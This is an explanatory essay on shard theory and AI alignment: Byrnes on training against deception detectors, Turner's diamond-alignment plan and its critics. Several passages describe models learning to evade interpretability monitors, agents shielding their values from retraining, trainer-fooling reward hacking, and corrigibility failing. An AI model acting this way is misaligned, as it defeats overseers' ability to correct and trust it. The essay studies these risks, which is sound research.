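Byrnes accepts, for language models, the standard objection that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts teaches it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026), he argues that brains partly escape the problem because they store beliefs and desires separately. Prediction errors train beliefs, and reward trains desires, so a reward that depends on beliefs does not directly push them to become harder to read. A week later he added the correction that an AI that happens to try a deception the detector misses will still become more likely to repeat it. People similarly find ways not to think about those they harm. Byrnes calls the approach "not-obviously-doomed" and concedes that it may not work at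 all.

The interpretability company Goodfire has tried something similar but cruder on a language model. In *Features as Rewards*, it used probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, to supply the reward for reducing false statements. Goodfire reports that the model made fewer false statements and that the probes still worked as monitors afterwards. This is encouraging for one kind of error, but it does not answer the objection about deception, because a model that makes things up is not trying to get past the probe.

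### Observations that could separate the accounts

Byrnes admits in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that his hypotheses about social instincts still need experiments and maps of the wiring between neurons. The most useful finding would be a circuit in which a learned predictor of, say, a friend's distress sends signals to inborn cells that trigger reward or punishment. If experiments showed that reward circuits receive only tastes, touches, faces and other direct signals, shard theory's simpler picture would look more plausible.

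Everyday pride and guilt are weak evidence for choosing between the two accounts, because a learned estimate can also rise at good news. An experiment would have to test whether people can learn something new from a private thought. If people came to prefer an arbitrary action only because it made them imagine a friend's approval, and the preference lasted without any real approval, the imagined approval would be acting as reward. Shard theorists could accommodate this result, but they would have to give up the idea that a record of outward rewards is enough to explain a person's values.

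The disagreement about AI is easier to test. Researchers could train two groups of agents under an overseer who misses a known share of violations, with the only difference being that the overseer catches every violation by one group early in training. If the agents with the strict start stayed honest even after they had met chances to cheat unseen, the result would favour the shard theorists' emphasis on early experience. If both groups ended up breaking the rules whenever nobody could see, it would favour Byrnes's pessimist.

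## Autumn 2022: how shards are said to compete and bargain

In Byrnes's model, each thought gets a single score, but shard theorists must explain how several shards together produce one action. In the second half of 2022 they described this process with words from markets and politics, such as bids, vetoes and coalitions. It is not clear how much of this vocabulary describes anything inside a network.

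### From several bids to one action

Suppose the baby in Pope and Turner's example has juice on one side of the room and a friendly adult on the other. With invented numbers, the bids for fetching the juice total 2 and those for going to the adult total 1, so she sets off for the juice. Then the adult smiles, and the total for going to the adult rises to 3.

Pope and Turner expect the planner to learn a penalty for switching, which would keep her from turning back and forth. With a penalty of 2, going to the adult now scores 1, so she carries on towards the juice.

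The juice shard bids in ways that have worked in the past. Its bids are fitted to the planner the baby had at the time, so they might work less well if the planner later changed.

A shard can also lose influence when the action it opposed turns out well, as the baby's wariness of adults did after a rewarded grab. Suppose a man in a sweet shop learns by the same update rule. He has a weight of 1 on seeing sweets, which pushes him towards buying, and a weight of −1 on thinking about his health, which pushes him away, so the probability that he buys is 50 per cent. He buys and gets a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, both weights rise by 0.5, to 1.5 and −0.5, which raises the probability of buying next time to 73 per cent.

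### Avoiding the sweet shop

A health shard that kept the man out of the shop would avoid this loss of influence. If it is an agentic shard, it is already active at the street corner and can steer him towards another street before he sees any sweets, much as the health shards keep the Oreos hidden. Rewards for healthy behaviour continue to strengthen it, while the sweets shard gets none. Shard theorists expect agentic shards to gain control of an agent in this way. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a later forum discussion, lists "Agentic shards will seize power" as one of nine main theses. One participant had long seen this as an objection to shard theory, and wondered whether the theory was meant to hold only until agentic shards took control.

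The health shard needs little sophistication to steer the man away from the sweet shop. If earlier visits ended in stomach ache, that punishment could have weakened his habit of turning into that street. Or his world model might predict that passing the shop will end in buying sweets, and the health shard would then bid against that route as it would against any plan that ends in sweets.

An example in Udell's overview requires more foresight. A student who dislikes their own selfish streak has an offer from a top law school. They turn it down, although the salary would help with their other goals, because they expect a career in prestigious law to reward that streak many times. In Udell's terms, the student's other shards use their influence "while they still have a veto". He finds this choice mysterious if the student has a fixed utility function. But someone with a fixed utility function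 could also refuse a career that would train them to act against it. The example is evidence only against a model in which nothing that happens to a person can change how they act.

Agents can also resist new values without foresight about their own training. In *peligrietzer's shortform*, the forum user peligrietzer considers someone who tries taking ketamine before studying maths and finds it very rewarding. The single reward creates only a weak shard for doing it again. In the sweet-shop example, a step size of 0.01 instead of 1 would have raised the probability of buying from 50 to only about 50.25 per cent. The person also learns what the drug leads to, and if an established shard opposes that, it can outweigh the new one next time. This protection works only if the harm becomes clear early, because after a hundred enjoyable doses the new shard has had time to grow.

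Avoidance might also weaken the sweets shard in absolute terms. Suppose regularisation, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, shrinks the shard's weights by 1 per cent at each update, and nothing reinforces them. After 100 updates, about 37 per cent of the shard's strength remains (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Nobody has measured this in an agent, and the figure depends on several assumptions. All of the fading comes from regularisation. Lang points out that under some algorithms an agent whose rewards stopped would keep its policy unchanged, so the sweets shard would remain at full strength. The speed of fading also depends on how quickly the weights shrink. If they shrank by one part in 100,000 per update, reaching 37 per cent would take about 100,000 updates.

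The calculation also assumes that the shard's strength is proportional to a single set of weights. If its signal passed through three layers whose weights each shrank by 1 per cent with each update, only about 5 per cent would remain after 100 updates. The calculation also assumes that the shard shares no weights with anything the agent still uses. Udell thinks shards may share the circuits that detect features of the world, so rewards at birthday parties might preserve the man's ability to recognise sweets.

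Avoiding the shop can also protect the sweets shard, because a man who never goes in won't have the disappointing visit that would weaken his habit of buying sweets.

### Coalitions and lapses

Udell treats the large, capable shards of an adult as players in a negotiation. They can affect one another only through their connections, the actions they jointly produce, and the brain's constant learning by prediction. Their aims conflict only in part. For example, shards for health and for friendship might both favour joining a running club over staying on the sofa, yet favour opposing choices at a birthday dinner. Small reflexive shards take no part in the bargaining, and Udell expects agentic shards with conflicting aims to work around them.

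Udell explains weakness of will by the limits of such a coalition. Someone might alternate between carefully avoiding bars and drinking heavily. Most of the time, a coalition of shards keeps them away from anything that would activate the drinking shard. If somebody hands them a drink at a wedding, that shard activates and takes over. This lapse is caused by a cue, whereas Ainslie's discounters lapse because a reward is close in time. Udell's explanation also suggests why years without alcohol may not end the risk, since the coalition has kept the drinking shard inactive without removing it.

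Udell also uses bargaining to explain moral reasoning. Shards that negotiate well might settle on one rule that satisfies each shard in the situations where that shard is active. A person with one shard for keeping promises and another for helping people in distress would look for a principle that gives acceptable answers in both kinds of case. Udell thinks this resembles testing a moral theory against one's intuitions. He adds that the bargain places no limits on what the rule requires in situations where none of the shards is active. Two people with the same everyday intuitions could therefore adopt principles that give very different answers in unfamiliar cases.

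Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan*, doubted that bargaining between self-preserving shards could fully explain human values. He gave his own concern for animals as an example. It came partly from the high status of such concern in his culture and partly from an abstract argument that animal suffering resembles human suffering. He also went vegan for a month and decided he had better moral intuitions when he didn't associate animals with food. He did not think a shard against animal suffering had simply defeated one that tolerated it. A shard theorist could describe the vegan month as a way of keeping a rival shard inactive, but the abstract argument is harder to describe as a shard's bid, because it seems to have extended a value Kwa already held to new cases.

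Kwa and Udell also listed what would have to be true for an alignment plan based on shards to work. One of Udell's conditions was that a few shards should not eliminate the others as the system became far more capable. His overview had suggested that even a small set of shards with human values could bargain for a share of what a powerful agent pursues, which assumes that stronger shards would have some reason to keep to the bargain.

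### What would enforce an agreement?

Suppose the sweets shard "agrees" to stay quiet on weekdays in return for cake on Sundays. People enforce agreements with each other through courts, deposits and reputations. A person can restrain the sweets shard by leaving their wallet at home on weekdays, but one side imposes that restriction on the other.

People also keep promises without courts when they expect to deal with each other again. Take a game in which two players each gain 3 per round by cooperating. A player who cheats gains 5 in that round, after which both get 1 in every later round. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, cooperation pays when

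3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least 0.5. The players must be able to notice cheating, remember it and care enough about later rounds. Two agentic shards might meet these conditions. A sweets shard that is active for only a minute in front of a shop window does not, because it does nothing that amounts to weighing later rounds. The parties to Ainslie's bargains can meet them because each is a whole person at a different time, with that person's memory and foresight.

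Training might produce the same behaviour without any promise between shards. If weekday restraint followed by Sunday cake brings more reward than a daily struggle, reinforcement will strengthen the computations that lead to this pattern. But the pattern will last only as long as rewards support it. It might also be simpler to say that the person now has one shard for eating cake on Sundays than that two shards have a treaty.

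Shards also differ from players in an ordinary game, who each have a separate payoff, because a single reward changes the whole network. A shard's gain is more influence over later decisions. This is closer to evolutionary game theory, in which biologists study strategies that spread when they succeed, even in animals that don't deliberate about them. Under this interpretation, shards can compete and cooperate without negotiating. The law student's choice then needs a different explanation, and a planner that can predict the effects of its own rewards would be enough to explain it.

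### Baker's two players

In October 2022, Garrett Baker complained that there was no way to attach numbers to the theory's concepts, which made any particular shard explanation hard to prove wrong. Baker's *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* starts with two shards, Fatman, which favours eating doughnuts, and Littleboy, which favours being thin. Each has a certain number of bids to spend in each context:

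| Context | Fatman | Littleboy |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Unremarkable room | 1 | 1 |

Baker did not know how to combine bids from different contexts. With one doughnut in the room and another next door, Fatman has 15 bids if the numbers are added and 50 if they are multiplied. Two doughnuts in one room probably shouldn't count twice as much as one, but Baker had no formula for the discount and thought the easiest way to find one was to run experiments. Baker also thought experiments would have to determine whether shards can see one another's plans or make binding commitments, and suspected that existing artificial agents were too simple to make commitments.

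Baker proposed a grid in which each square contains a doughnut, a mirror or nothing. The agent can move in four directions or eat. Eating a doughnut brings a reward of 1 at once and a penalty of 10 several steps later, but eating one some steps after seeing a mirror earns 0. Avoiding a room with a doughnut earns 0.5. Baker offered these rewards as a rough sketch, and they might not produce Fatman. If the penalty arrives after five steps and the algorithm multiplies later rewards by 0.9 for each step, eating is worth 1 − 5.9, or −4.9, and training will discourage it. If the algorithm multiplies them by 0.5 instead, eating is worth about 0.7, and a doughnut shard can form. Baker wanted a reward function that would reliably produce a chosen set of shards, so that researchers could watch their bidding power change. The next step would be to look for the shards in the network, for example by changing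 the rewards and seeing which weights moved.

When a reader asked how the framework could be tested, Baker gave the example of an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. The agent might have one shard for going towards cheese and another for going to the top right corner, with strengths that depend on the distance to the cheese. This account would be wrong if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicted the agent's moves. It would also fail if the function only listed the agent's move in every situation, because that would explain nothing.

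The reader then asked whether shards are supposed to be reasonably farsighted maximisers of expected utility, and whether this is what stops people from attributing any behaviour to a shard. Baker replied, "Basically, yes." This requirement makes the framework easier to test, but it excludes the reflexes that Pope and Turner also count as shards. Farsighted shards are closer to the committee members of earlier subagent models.

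Baker's questions arise because Pope, Turner and Udell had not specified what form a bid takes. It might be a number attached to a plan, a veto, or a memory that comes to mind at a useful moment. They also had not said how to compare the weights of different shards or where plans come from, which matters because a health shard can back a detour only if the planner generates it.

There was also no rule for combining bids, and Baker's choice between adding and multiplying them has no definite meaning until someone fixes their scale. If the bids are logarithms of the shards' strengths, adding the bids is the same as multiplying the strengths. Lang later gave one formula for adding bids. With the numbers in Baker's table, an experimenter could tell the two rules apart by putting the agent in a room with a doughnut and a mirror, with another doughnut next door. Fatman would hold 16 of the 28 bids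 (57 per cent) if the numbers add, and 50 of 60 (83 per cent) if they multiply.

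## October 2022: the plan for an AI that values diamonds

Baker wanted rewards that would reliably produce a chosen set of shards. About two weeks earlier, in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (October 2022), Turner had described a training process that might give a very capable AI one chosen value, a desire for diamonds. He invented most of the details and said many would turn out to be wrong, but the plan is specific enough for critics to say which step they expect to fail.

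### A simple goal that is hard to install

The diamond problem is older than shard theory. *Diamond maximizer*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained open problems in alignment, describes the problem of writing a program that would create as much diamond as physically possible if someone ran it on an impossibly large computer. A carbon atom counts as diamond while it is bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and the program should maximise the total time that atoms spend in this state. This setup removes the difficulties of defining human happiness and of limited computing power.

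Even so, it is hard to connect this definition to whatever the AI learns about the world. Suppose the programmers write a rule that counts entries in a list of atoms, and the AI then discovers a better theory of physics that has no list of atoms, so the rule no longer refers to anything. Alignment researchers call this problem ontology identification, and it resembles Turner's argument that genes can't find a learned concept of death. Rewarding the AI whenever its camera shows a diamond isn't enough either, because a photograph of a diamond held in front of the camera would earn the same reward. The AI has to care about diamonds as its world model represents them, and keep caring as the model improves.

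Turner made the goal easier by asking only for an AI that makes a lot of diamonds, perhaps among other pursuits. In a note added that December, he called an agent devoted to a single quantity "extremely hard and anti-natural". He accepted that the AI in his story kills everyone, because he was only asking whether trainers could give an AI a value they had picked in advance. He also thought human-level AI was more likely to come from language modelling than from the robot training he described.

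### The training, stage by stage

| Stage | What the trainers do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Train a network to predict images, text and other data, then to imitate people | The network forms a concept of diamond close to the human one |
| First rewards | Reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other things | The rewards attach approaching to that concept and not to a substitute |
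| Lotteries | Reward choices that yield more diamonds on average | The preference for more diamonds extends to unfamiliar choices |
| Harder tasks | Set mazes, chess and other tasks that all end beside a diamond, with a reward | The diamond shard stays influential while other skills grow |
| Reflection | Keep training the network to predict what it will observe | The agent understands its own training only after diamonds have become its main concern |
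| Settling its values | Nothing more | Diamonds keep a large place when the shards agree on common goals |

The pretraining data contains more about diamonds than usual, and some of the people the network imitates walk towards diamonds because they want them. Turner relies here on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the conjecture that different learners arrive at many of the same concepts. One commenter praised his concreteness but thought he vastly overestimated how natural the concept of a diamond is.

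In the next stage, the trainers use policy gradients to strengthen a reflex that amounts to "if a diamond is near, approach it". To rule out substitutes such as "approach shiny things", they sometimes replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalise the agent for approaching. The two-weight policy from the juice example shows how this could work. Let one weight respond to diamonds and the other to anything shiny, with both starting at 0 and a step size of 1. The agent approaches a diamond and gets a reward of 1, which raises both weights to 0.5. It then approaches a sapphire and gets a reward of −1, which lowers the shininess weight to 0.12. After one more approach to each, the diamond weight is 0.85 and the shininess weight is 0.09, so the agent approaches diamonds 72 per cent of the time and sapphires 52 per cent. This depends on the network having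 a separate diamond feature, because no schedule of rewards could teach a network with only a shininess feature to tell diamonds from sapphires.

Turner places this stage early because an agent that doesn't yet know it is in training can't fake the preferences its trainers want to see. If it avoids sapphires, it does so because sapphires don't attract it.

Turner also thinks that the trainers never need an exact definition of a diamond. The more strongly an object activates the agent's diamond concept, the stronger the pull towards it, so a smarter version of the agent should steer towards typical diamonds. He uses an analogy to explain why the agent wouldn't look for some strange object that activates the concept more strongly than any diamond. If he searched for whatever would most convince him that he was with his friends, he would probably end up daydreaming. His friendship shard would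 bid against that plan because its predicted result contains no friends. A commenter asked how searching for a plan that fools oneself differs from thinking long and hard about what to do, since both end with the plan that appeals most. Turner called it a good question and said he was still working on an answer.

The lotteries teach the agent to want more diamonds, not just some. For example, it might choose between two diamonds for certain and an even chance of five. Choosing the two brings a penalty, and choosing the gamble, which yields 2.5 diamonds on average, brings a reward. Turner accepts that this training may also give the agent a weak shard for reward itself.

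When the tasks become harder, the agent learns to plan, and the diamond shard learns to use that planning ability. The shard can then favour plans that no one ever rewarded, such as taking over server farms. The agent also acquires a weak shard for human approval and a shard for seeking power, because power helps with many tasks.

The agent becomes reflective because it has to predict its own behaviour. Turner compares this with someone who wants pretzels only when a bag is in front of them. Unless they know this about themselves, they will wrongly predict that they can walk past the bag without eating any. An agent that also understands its training can foresee which updates would weaken its interest in diamonds, and it avoids them for the same reason that Turner's robot leaves its reward button alone. Unlike a person, it can also test an update on a copy of itself, or restore an earlier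 version if its values have shifted. Finally, the shards coordinate instead of working against one another. For example, a shard for looking at nearby diamonds gives way when the agent has a brief chance to acquire a hundred distant ones, since the agent can look at the nearby ones afterwards.

One commenter objected that Turner says little about how shards develop from reflexes into something like rational agents that negotiate. Alignment researchers already had this problem for whole agents, and the commenter thought shard theory had moved it to the shards within an agent. Turner replied that the gap was smaller than the commenter suggested but still substantial.

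### When the trainers make mistakes

Wentworth thought most pieces of the story were right, but saw a fatal flaw in the second stage. Turner had assumed that the trainers reward the agent exactly when it approaches a real diamond. If they sometimes make mistakes, an agent that has learned what the trainers reward will earn more reward than one that has learned to like diamonds, so its computations will receive more reinforcement.

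Pope answered that a network is unlikely to discover the process behind its rewards, just as people don't discover their reward circuits by being rewarded and have to learn about them from neuroscience. Wentworth replied that the agent only needs to pick up a simple pattern in the mistakes. He recalled a simulated robot, trained on human judgements, that learned to hold its gripper in front of a ball so that it seemed to be grasping the ball.

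Suppose the trainers mistake cut glass for diamond, and the policy has one weight for diamonds and another for things that look like diamonds to the trainers. Rewarding the agent for approaching a real diamond raises both weights to 0.5, and then rewarding it for approaching the glass raises the second to 0.88. The agent now approaches real diamonds with probability 0.80 and glass with probability 0.71. Wentworth is right that the mistake favours the wrong feature, but the diamond weight is still 0.5, which fits Pope's view that training produces many overlapping shards. Pope expected such an agent to prefer cut and polished stones, as its trainers do.

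Turner made the same point with an example. If he rewarded the agent on 99 per cent of its approaches to cut gems and 90 per cent of its approaches to uncut ones, it would come to like cut gems somewhat more, which he did not consider a disaster. Such errors are fairly harmless because both kinds of gem are diamonds. Rewarding the agent for approaching glass is worse. If a later planner treated the two weights as values, a real diamond would be worth 1.38 and a piece of glass 0.88, and the agent would manufacture glass whenever it cost less than about 64 per cent as much as diamond. Turner's reply therefore works for errors that change which diamonds the agent prefers, but not for errors that reward a cheap imitation.

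Wentworth also pointed out that the training never rewards the agent for making diamonds, so the agent might want only to be near them, or even dislike distant ones. Turner agreed that the trainers could add tasks in which the agent makes diamonds, but guessed they wouldn't need to. He gave the example that he would like to see humanity build swarms of solar collectors around stars, though nobody had ever rewarded him for building one.

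### Can new skills crowd out the diamonds?

Leon Lang was unsure why the agent would go on caring about diamonds while it learned chess and mazes. He wrote the policy as a sum of shards:

π(o) = softmax(Σᵢ sᵢ(o) · fᵢ(o))

Here *o* is the observation, sᵢ(o) is how active shard *i* is, from 0 to 1, and fᵢ(o) lists its bids for each action. The softmax function turns the totals into probabilities, as it did for the agent at the fork in the corridor. The diamond shard starts with an activity near 1 almost everywhere. When mazes arrive, training might teach the diamond shard to solve them. Or it might build a separate maze shard that ignores diamonds, while the diamond shard's activity in mazes falls. Lang thought building a separate shard could be easier if the diamond shard had already become complicated. If this happened often enough, the diamond shard would lose all its influence.

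Turner agreed that the diamond shard could lose influence, but called this a quantitative question. His plan had never required the shard to be active in every task, since an agent that likes games as well as diamonds will still make diamonds. He added that trying a fun new activity doesn't erase a person's other important values.

However, the size of each loss matters a great deal. If each new kind of task took away 5 per cent of the contexts in which the diamond shard was still active, the shard would keep 36 per cent of its original contexts after twenty kinds of task. If each took away 0.5 per cent, it would keep 90 per cent. Shard theory doesn't predict which figure is closer. Turner's comparison with people doesn't settle the question either, because people are still rewarded for their old values while they take up new hobbies.

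Turner puts a diamond at the end of each task to keep the diamond shard in use. But this recreates the problem of the CoinRun agents, because "reach the exit" earns the same reward in his mazes as "reach the diamond". He expects a different result because his agent already has a diamond shard before it enters a maze, and gradient starvation should protect a feature that was learned first. But starvation can also work against the diamond shard, because once a maze habit finds the exit nearly every time, the updates are close to zero and further diamonds strengthen almost nothing. As with CoinRun, it might help to put the diamond down a side passage in a few mazes, so that the agent has to keep looking for it.

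The plan depends on early training having a lasting effect, and another commenter doubted that it would in very large networks. Each update changes a large network only slightly, so the network may keep many hypotheses at once instead of building on whichever succeeded first. The commenter added that larger networks usually train on more data, which might restore the effect. Turner pointed to experiments in which image classifiers of different designs learned the same examples in roughly the same order, so studying small networks might help us understand large ones. But those experiments tested image recognition and do not show that a preference learned first will last.

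Charlie Steiner made a related complaint in *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (January 2023). He wrote that the plan needs "magic", meaning steps that nobody yet knows how to carry out. For example, someone has to decide how many times the AI should approach a diamond before it plays its first game of chess. If values form robustly, almost any choice will work, but we would first have to find out whether they do.

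### Soares's reply

A week after Turner's essay, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers had posed the original diamond problem, replied with *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (October 2022). He argued that training centred on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. To make the robot think, the trainers would have to reward it for tasks that require thought, and those rewards would instil other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

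Turner answered that his tasks already included chess and difficult mazes. He also suggested that an agent that has learned to imitate human skills might surpass people once reward has taught it when to use each one. He compared this to the way simple statistical formulas often beat human experts, who know which facts matter but weigh them badly. He agreed that the agent would acquire other values too. His reply answers the objection that the robot would be stupid, but it leaves open how much the other values would matter.

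Soares thought the agent's other values would matter more than diamonds. He expected it to value things that merely accompanied diamonds in training, such as glitter, stylishly cut stones, or being close to a diamond. He called these "shattered correlates" of the training objective and argued that the world that best satisfied them would probably be full of something other than diamonds. Turner asked why the agent would value these things "rather than" diamonds, and not both. He argued that a strong diamond shard would bid against any plan that led to no diamonds. He expected the shards to share resources, perhaps using one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples.

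Sharing is plausible when the shards favor different materials, but less so when one favors diamonds and another favors anything that glitters. Glass would satisfy the second shard with fewer resources, and making it would use energy that could go to diamonds. Turner's reply also assumes a strong diamond shard, which Soares doubted the training would produce.

Soares's last worry was that reflection could change an agent's values in unexpected ways. Most people could not kill a hundred thousand others one by one, he wrote, but someone can still drop a nuclear bomb. Noticing this, a person might conclude that they should care more about distant people, or that they needn't care so much about nearby ones. The stronger feeling doesn't always win, either. Someone who loves mocking their opponents but feels faintly uneasy about it may end up siding with the unease. Turner agreed that a shard can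 lose in this way if it is inactive during reflection and directly conflicts with shards that are active. He thought a diamond shard would be less likely to lose, because valuing diamonds conflicts with most other goals only over resources.

One commenter expected the shards most closely tied to thinking, such as those for science or power, to have the advantage. They compared weaker shards to an urge to eat ice cream, which a person plans around without regarding ice cream as morally important. Another commenter suggested treating reflection as one more context and rewarding the agent whenever it concludes that it wants more diamonds. But the trainers would be rewarding what the agent reports about its reflection, so Byrnes's objection to rewards based only on behaviour applies. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen offered teenage nihilism as a counterexample to the idea that values protect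 themselves when people reflect, though he noted that the phase soon passes.

In the discussion, one commenter asked whether people stop having children as they become smarter and richer, given that evolution instilled separate drives rather than a single wish to spread one's genes. Another answered that to some extent they do, since birth rates fall with education and income and in many places are already too low to replace the population. The human case bears on Soares's prediction in two ways. Most people in rich countries still want children, so proxies can survive a large increase in knowledge and power. But contraception shows how quickly a new technology can stop a proxy from producing what it used to.

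Soares added that the original problem was meant to teach researchers how to point a mind at any target, and that Turner's plan would not teach them this even if it worked. Turner compared his plan to advising people to solve computer vision with deep learning, which was good advice even though no one who gave it could have said which features the networks would learn.

### Is a partial success worth having?

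Udell had proposed a broader plan in August 2022, in *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme*. Researchers would first work out how training produces values and learn to read a model's reasoning from the text it writes before it acts. They would then install a chosen value, such as niceness or a willingness to accept correction, in a powerful language model, and use the model to help solve the rest of the alignment problem. Udell admitted that the first two steps contain almost all of the original problem.

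His team began with language models that played text adventures. GPT-2 invented moves such as succeeding in getting the gold out of a locked box, so the team switched to the larger GPT-J. Minecraft agents were too clumsy to be useful, because nobody could tell whether a strange action came from a value or a blunder. Wentworth, who was supervising the programme, doubted that a model's written reasoning would show its values, since the text captures only part of the computation. He advised starting with toy models, where researchers could find out how a network represents a value. Udell feared that very small agents would have values too simple to help researchers understand large ones.

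In his earlier *Shard Theory* overview, Udell argues that partial success would be valuable. He describes any human-value shards in an agent as "our representatives on the inside" when its shards bargain with one another. Even a small share of everything a superintelligence could reach would be enormous. On this view, a training method that works half as well achieves perhaps half as much, whereas many alignment researchers expect a near miss to be worth nothing.

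Turner's own story is a problem for this view. His finished agent has a weak shard for human approval, active mainly near people in settings like those of its early training, and it still kills everyone. A defender can reply that wanting approval is different from caring about people, but an agent with a weak shard for caring could do the same if that shard were inactive when the important decisions were made. Wentworth also argued, in his exchange with Pope and Turner, that if shards vote, a group that holds most of the votes and tends to agree can control every decision. A shard with a tenth of the votes may then have much less than a tenth of the influence.

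Kwa's *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan*, written a month after Udell's scheme, considers a version in which trainers make the AI corrigible, meaning willing to let people modify it, and then make it far more capable. According to Kwa and Udell, the plan works only if the relation between rewards and behaviour is simple enough for researchers to work out which rewards would produce a desired value, and if what they learn from weak models also holds for powerful ones.

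Kwa then described how a corrigibility shard could fail. It might respond only to situations that no longer occur once the AI is much more capable, stay simple while competing shards become more intelligent, or allow other parts of the AI to overwrite it. Overwriting is a particular problem for corrigibility. Turner's diamond shard survives by resisting change, but a corrigibility shard has to resist changes from the rest of the AI while accepting changes from people, even to the shard itself. A corrigibility shard could also be too strong. If it vetoes every plan that might work against people, and a more powerful planner proposes more such plans, the AI may end up doing nothing useful.

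Kwa doubted that this was easier than solving outer and inner alignment. Researchers would still have to describe the behaviour they want, find rewards that produce it, and predict how the resulting values would settle as the AI improved. As in the mazes with red doors, they could not tell from behaviour in training alone which value they had produced. Turner disagreed with the comparison because he thought shard theory followed the way minds naturally form values, while the older approach went against it.

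### How to test the plan

The early stages are the most convincing. Many networks can now recognise and describe diamonds in pictures, so the first assumption probably holds for ordinary diamonds. The swapped objects are a reasonable way to attach a reflex to the concept. The weakest points are the mistaken rewards that favour imitations and the long series of tasks that can be solved without caring about diamonds. An experimenter could study both without building anything dangerous.

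One test would start with several copies of a pretrained network that already recognises diamonds. Some copies would go through the trials with swapped objects before starting on the mazes, while others would get the same number of each, mixed together from the beginning. Within each group, the experimenter would vary the number of trials and reward some copies for approaching cut glass. Every copy would then learn a series of new tasks. After each task, the experimenter would test the copy, without further training, in mazes with a diamond down a side passage and a piece of glass at the exit.

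If Turner is right, the copies that met diamonds first should keep taking detours to reach them, and occasional reward errors should weaken the habit without replacing it. If Lang's worry is justified, the detours should become rarer with each new kind of task. If Wentworth is right about the labels, the copies rewarded for approaching glass should increasingly go straight to the exit. The experimenter would also need to suppress the network's diamond feature and check that the detours stop, since a network could learn to search side passages for some other reason. The later stages are much harder to test because they require an agent that understands its own training well enough to protect its values from it.

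## Late 2022 to 2023: what is a shard, and is this a theory?

An experimenter can suppress a network's diamond feature, but in late 2022 nobody had a procedure for finding a diamond shard. Readers who sympathised with Pope and Turner began asking what exactly to look for. Several wrote their own versions of the theory, partly to check that they understood it.

### Computations with a shared history

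Pope and Turner define a shard as the contextually activated computations that are "downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". For example, a baby's habits of grabbing a pouch and turning round to look for one belong to the same shard because rewards for sugar produced both. The habits don't have to use the same neurons or involve a goal.

Paraphrases changed this definition in small ways that matter. CHAI describes shards as influences on decisions, formed by reinforcement events. This drops the requirement that the events be similar, which was the only way to tell one shard from another. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* entry describes shards as computations that activate in certain contexts and steer behaviour, so an inborn reflex such as blinking would count as one. Lang defines a shard as computations that were useful for steering towards reward in the past. If an agent does something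 useless just before a reward arrives, the update strengthens that action too, but Lang noticed that, oddly, his definition excludes it from any shard because it was never useful. Pope and Turner's wording includes it, since it has the same reinforcement history as the rest of the shard.

Defining shards by their history also makes them hard to find in a trained network. A second network could learn to predict a trained agent's every move and copy it, without ever receiving a reward. It would behave exactly like the agent, but on a literal reading of the definition it would have no shards. A shard theorist could count any training signal as reinforcement, but the definition would then cover nearly everything a network learns.

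It is also unclear when two rewards count as similar. Juice and cake both reward the baby through sugar, but they lead to different habits. One forum writer later proposed saving every change that reinforcement learning makes to a network's parameters, then training a sparse autoencoder on the changes. This second network would learn to rebuild each change from a few recurring patterns, and each pattern would be a shard. Two rewards would count as similar if they changed the first network in similar ways.

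The writer saw practical problems. Each update contains one number per parameter, so 10,000 updates to a network with a billion parameters come to 10 trillion numbers. It may also be impossible to rebuild the updates from only a few patterns. The writer called the choices somewhat arbitrary and had not tried the method.

Millidge, who had worked on reinforcement learning and the neuroscience of decisions, thought of shards as cached behaviours. A network trained by policy gradients stores what worked and doesn't search for reward afresh, just as someone who has memorised the multiplication tables recalls seven times eight instead of working it out. He thought this explained why such an agent need not aim at reward, but not why the stored behaviour should come in competing pieces. He concluded that the theory also needs the claim that training builds several fairly independent subnetworks,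 each favouring certain actions.

Millidge could imagine networks that work differently. One might select the best action in its early layers and use the remaining layers to carry it out, so that actions never compete. Or each reward might slightly adjust the whole network, leaving one large circuit that nobody could usefully divide. The evidence at the time was mixed. Researchers had found tightly intertwined circuits in an image-recognition network, but in language models they had isolated some circuits that each did one job. Hardly anyone had looked inside a large network trained by policy gradients.

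He also remarked that shard theorists seemed to be reinventing behaviourism, which explains actions by past rewards and punishments, for agents that it happened to describe correctly. Turner thought the two theories differed in what reward acts on. If you touched a hot stove while convinced that you were trying to ride a bicycle, he wrote, the pain would make you avoid bicycles, because credit assignment acts on what is happening in the brain, regardless of what the hand is doing. Another forum user replied that some behaviourists do consider the learner's state of mind, and cited a trainer whose horse tried one ear position after another once it had worked out that it was getting grain for what it did with its ears.

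### Nine theses and ten claims

In December 2022, LawrenceC divided the theory into nine theses and gave his opinion of each.

| Thesis | LawrenceC's opinion |
|---|---|
| Agents are made of shards | Doesn't know how to identify a shard in a network, or in himself |
| Shards care about things in the agent's world model | Agrees that capable agents have world models |
| Shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped | Finds no specific claim about how bidding works |
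| The reward function is a poor model of what the agent pursues | Considers it a decent first approximation |
| Agentic shards will seize power | Expects agents to become more agentic, but perhaps because shards merge |
| Values depend heavily on the path of training and little on the network's design | Expects varied training to remove many odd values, and is confused about design |
| Trainers can reliably produce chosen values by varying the rewards | Possible in principle, but probably hard |
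| Goal misgeneralization is not a problem for alignment | Still finds it useful to treat it as a separate problem |
| The theory is a good model of how people form values | Doesn't recognise his own experience in it |

In the eighth thesis, shard theorists accept that an agent will learn something other than what its reward function measures. But they think researchers who understood the learning process could choose an imperfect reward function whose flaws would cancel out this error, so that the agent still learned good values.

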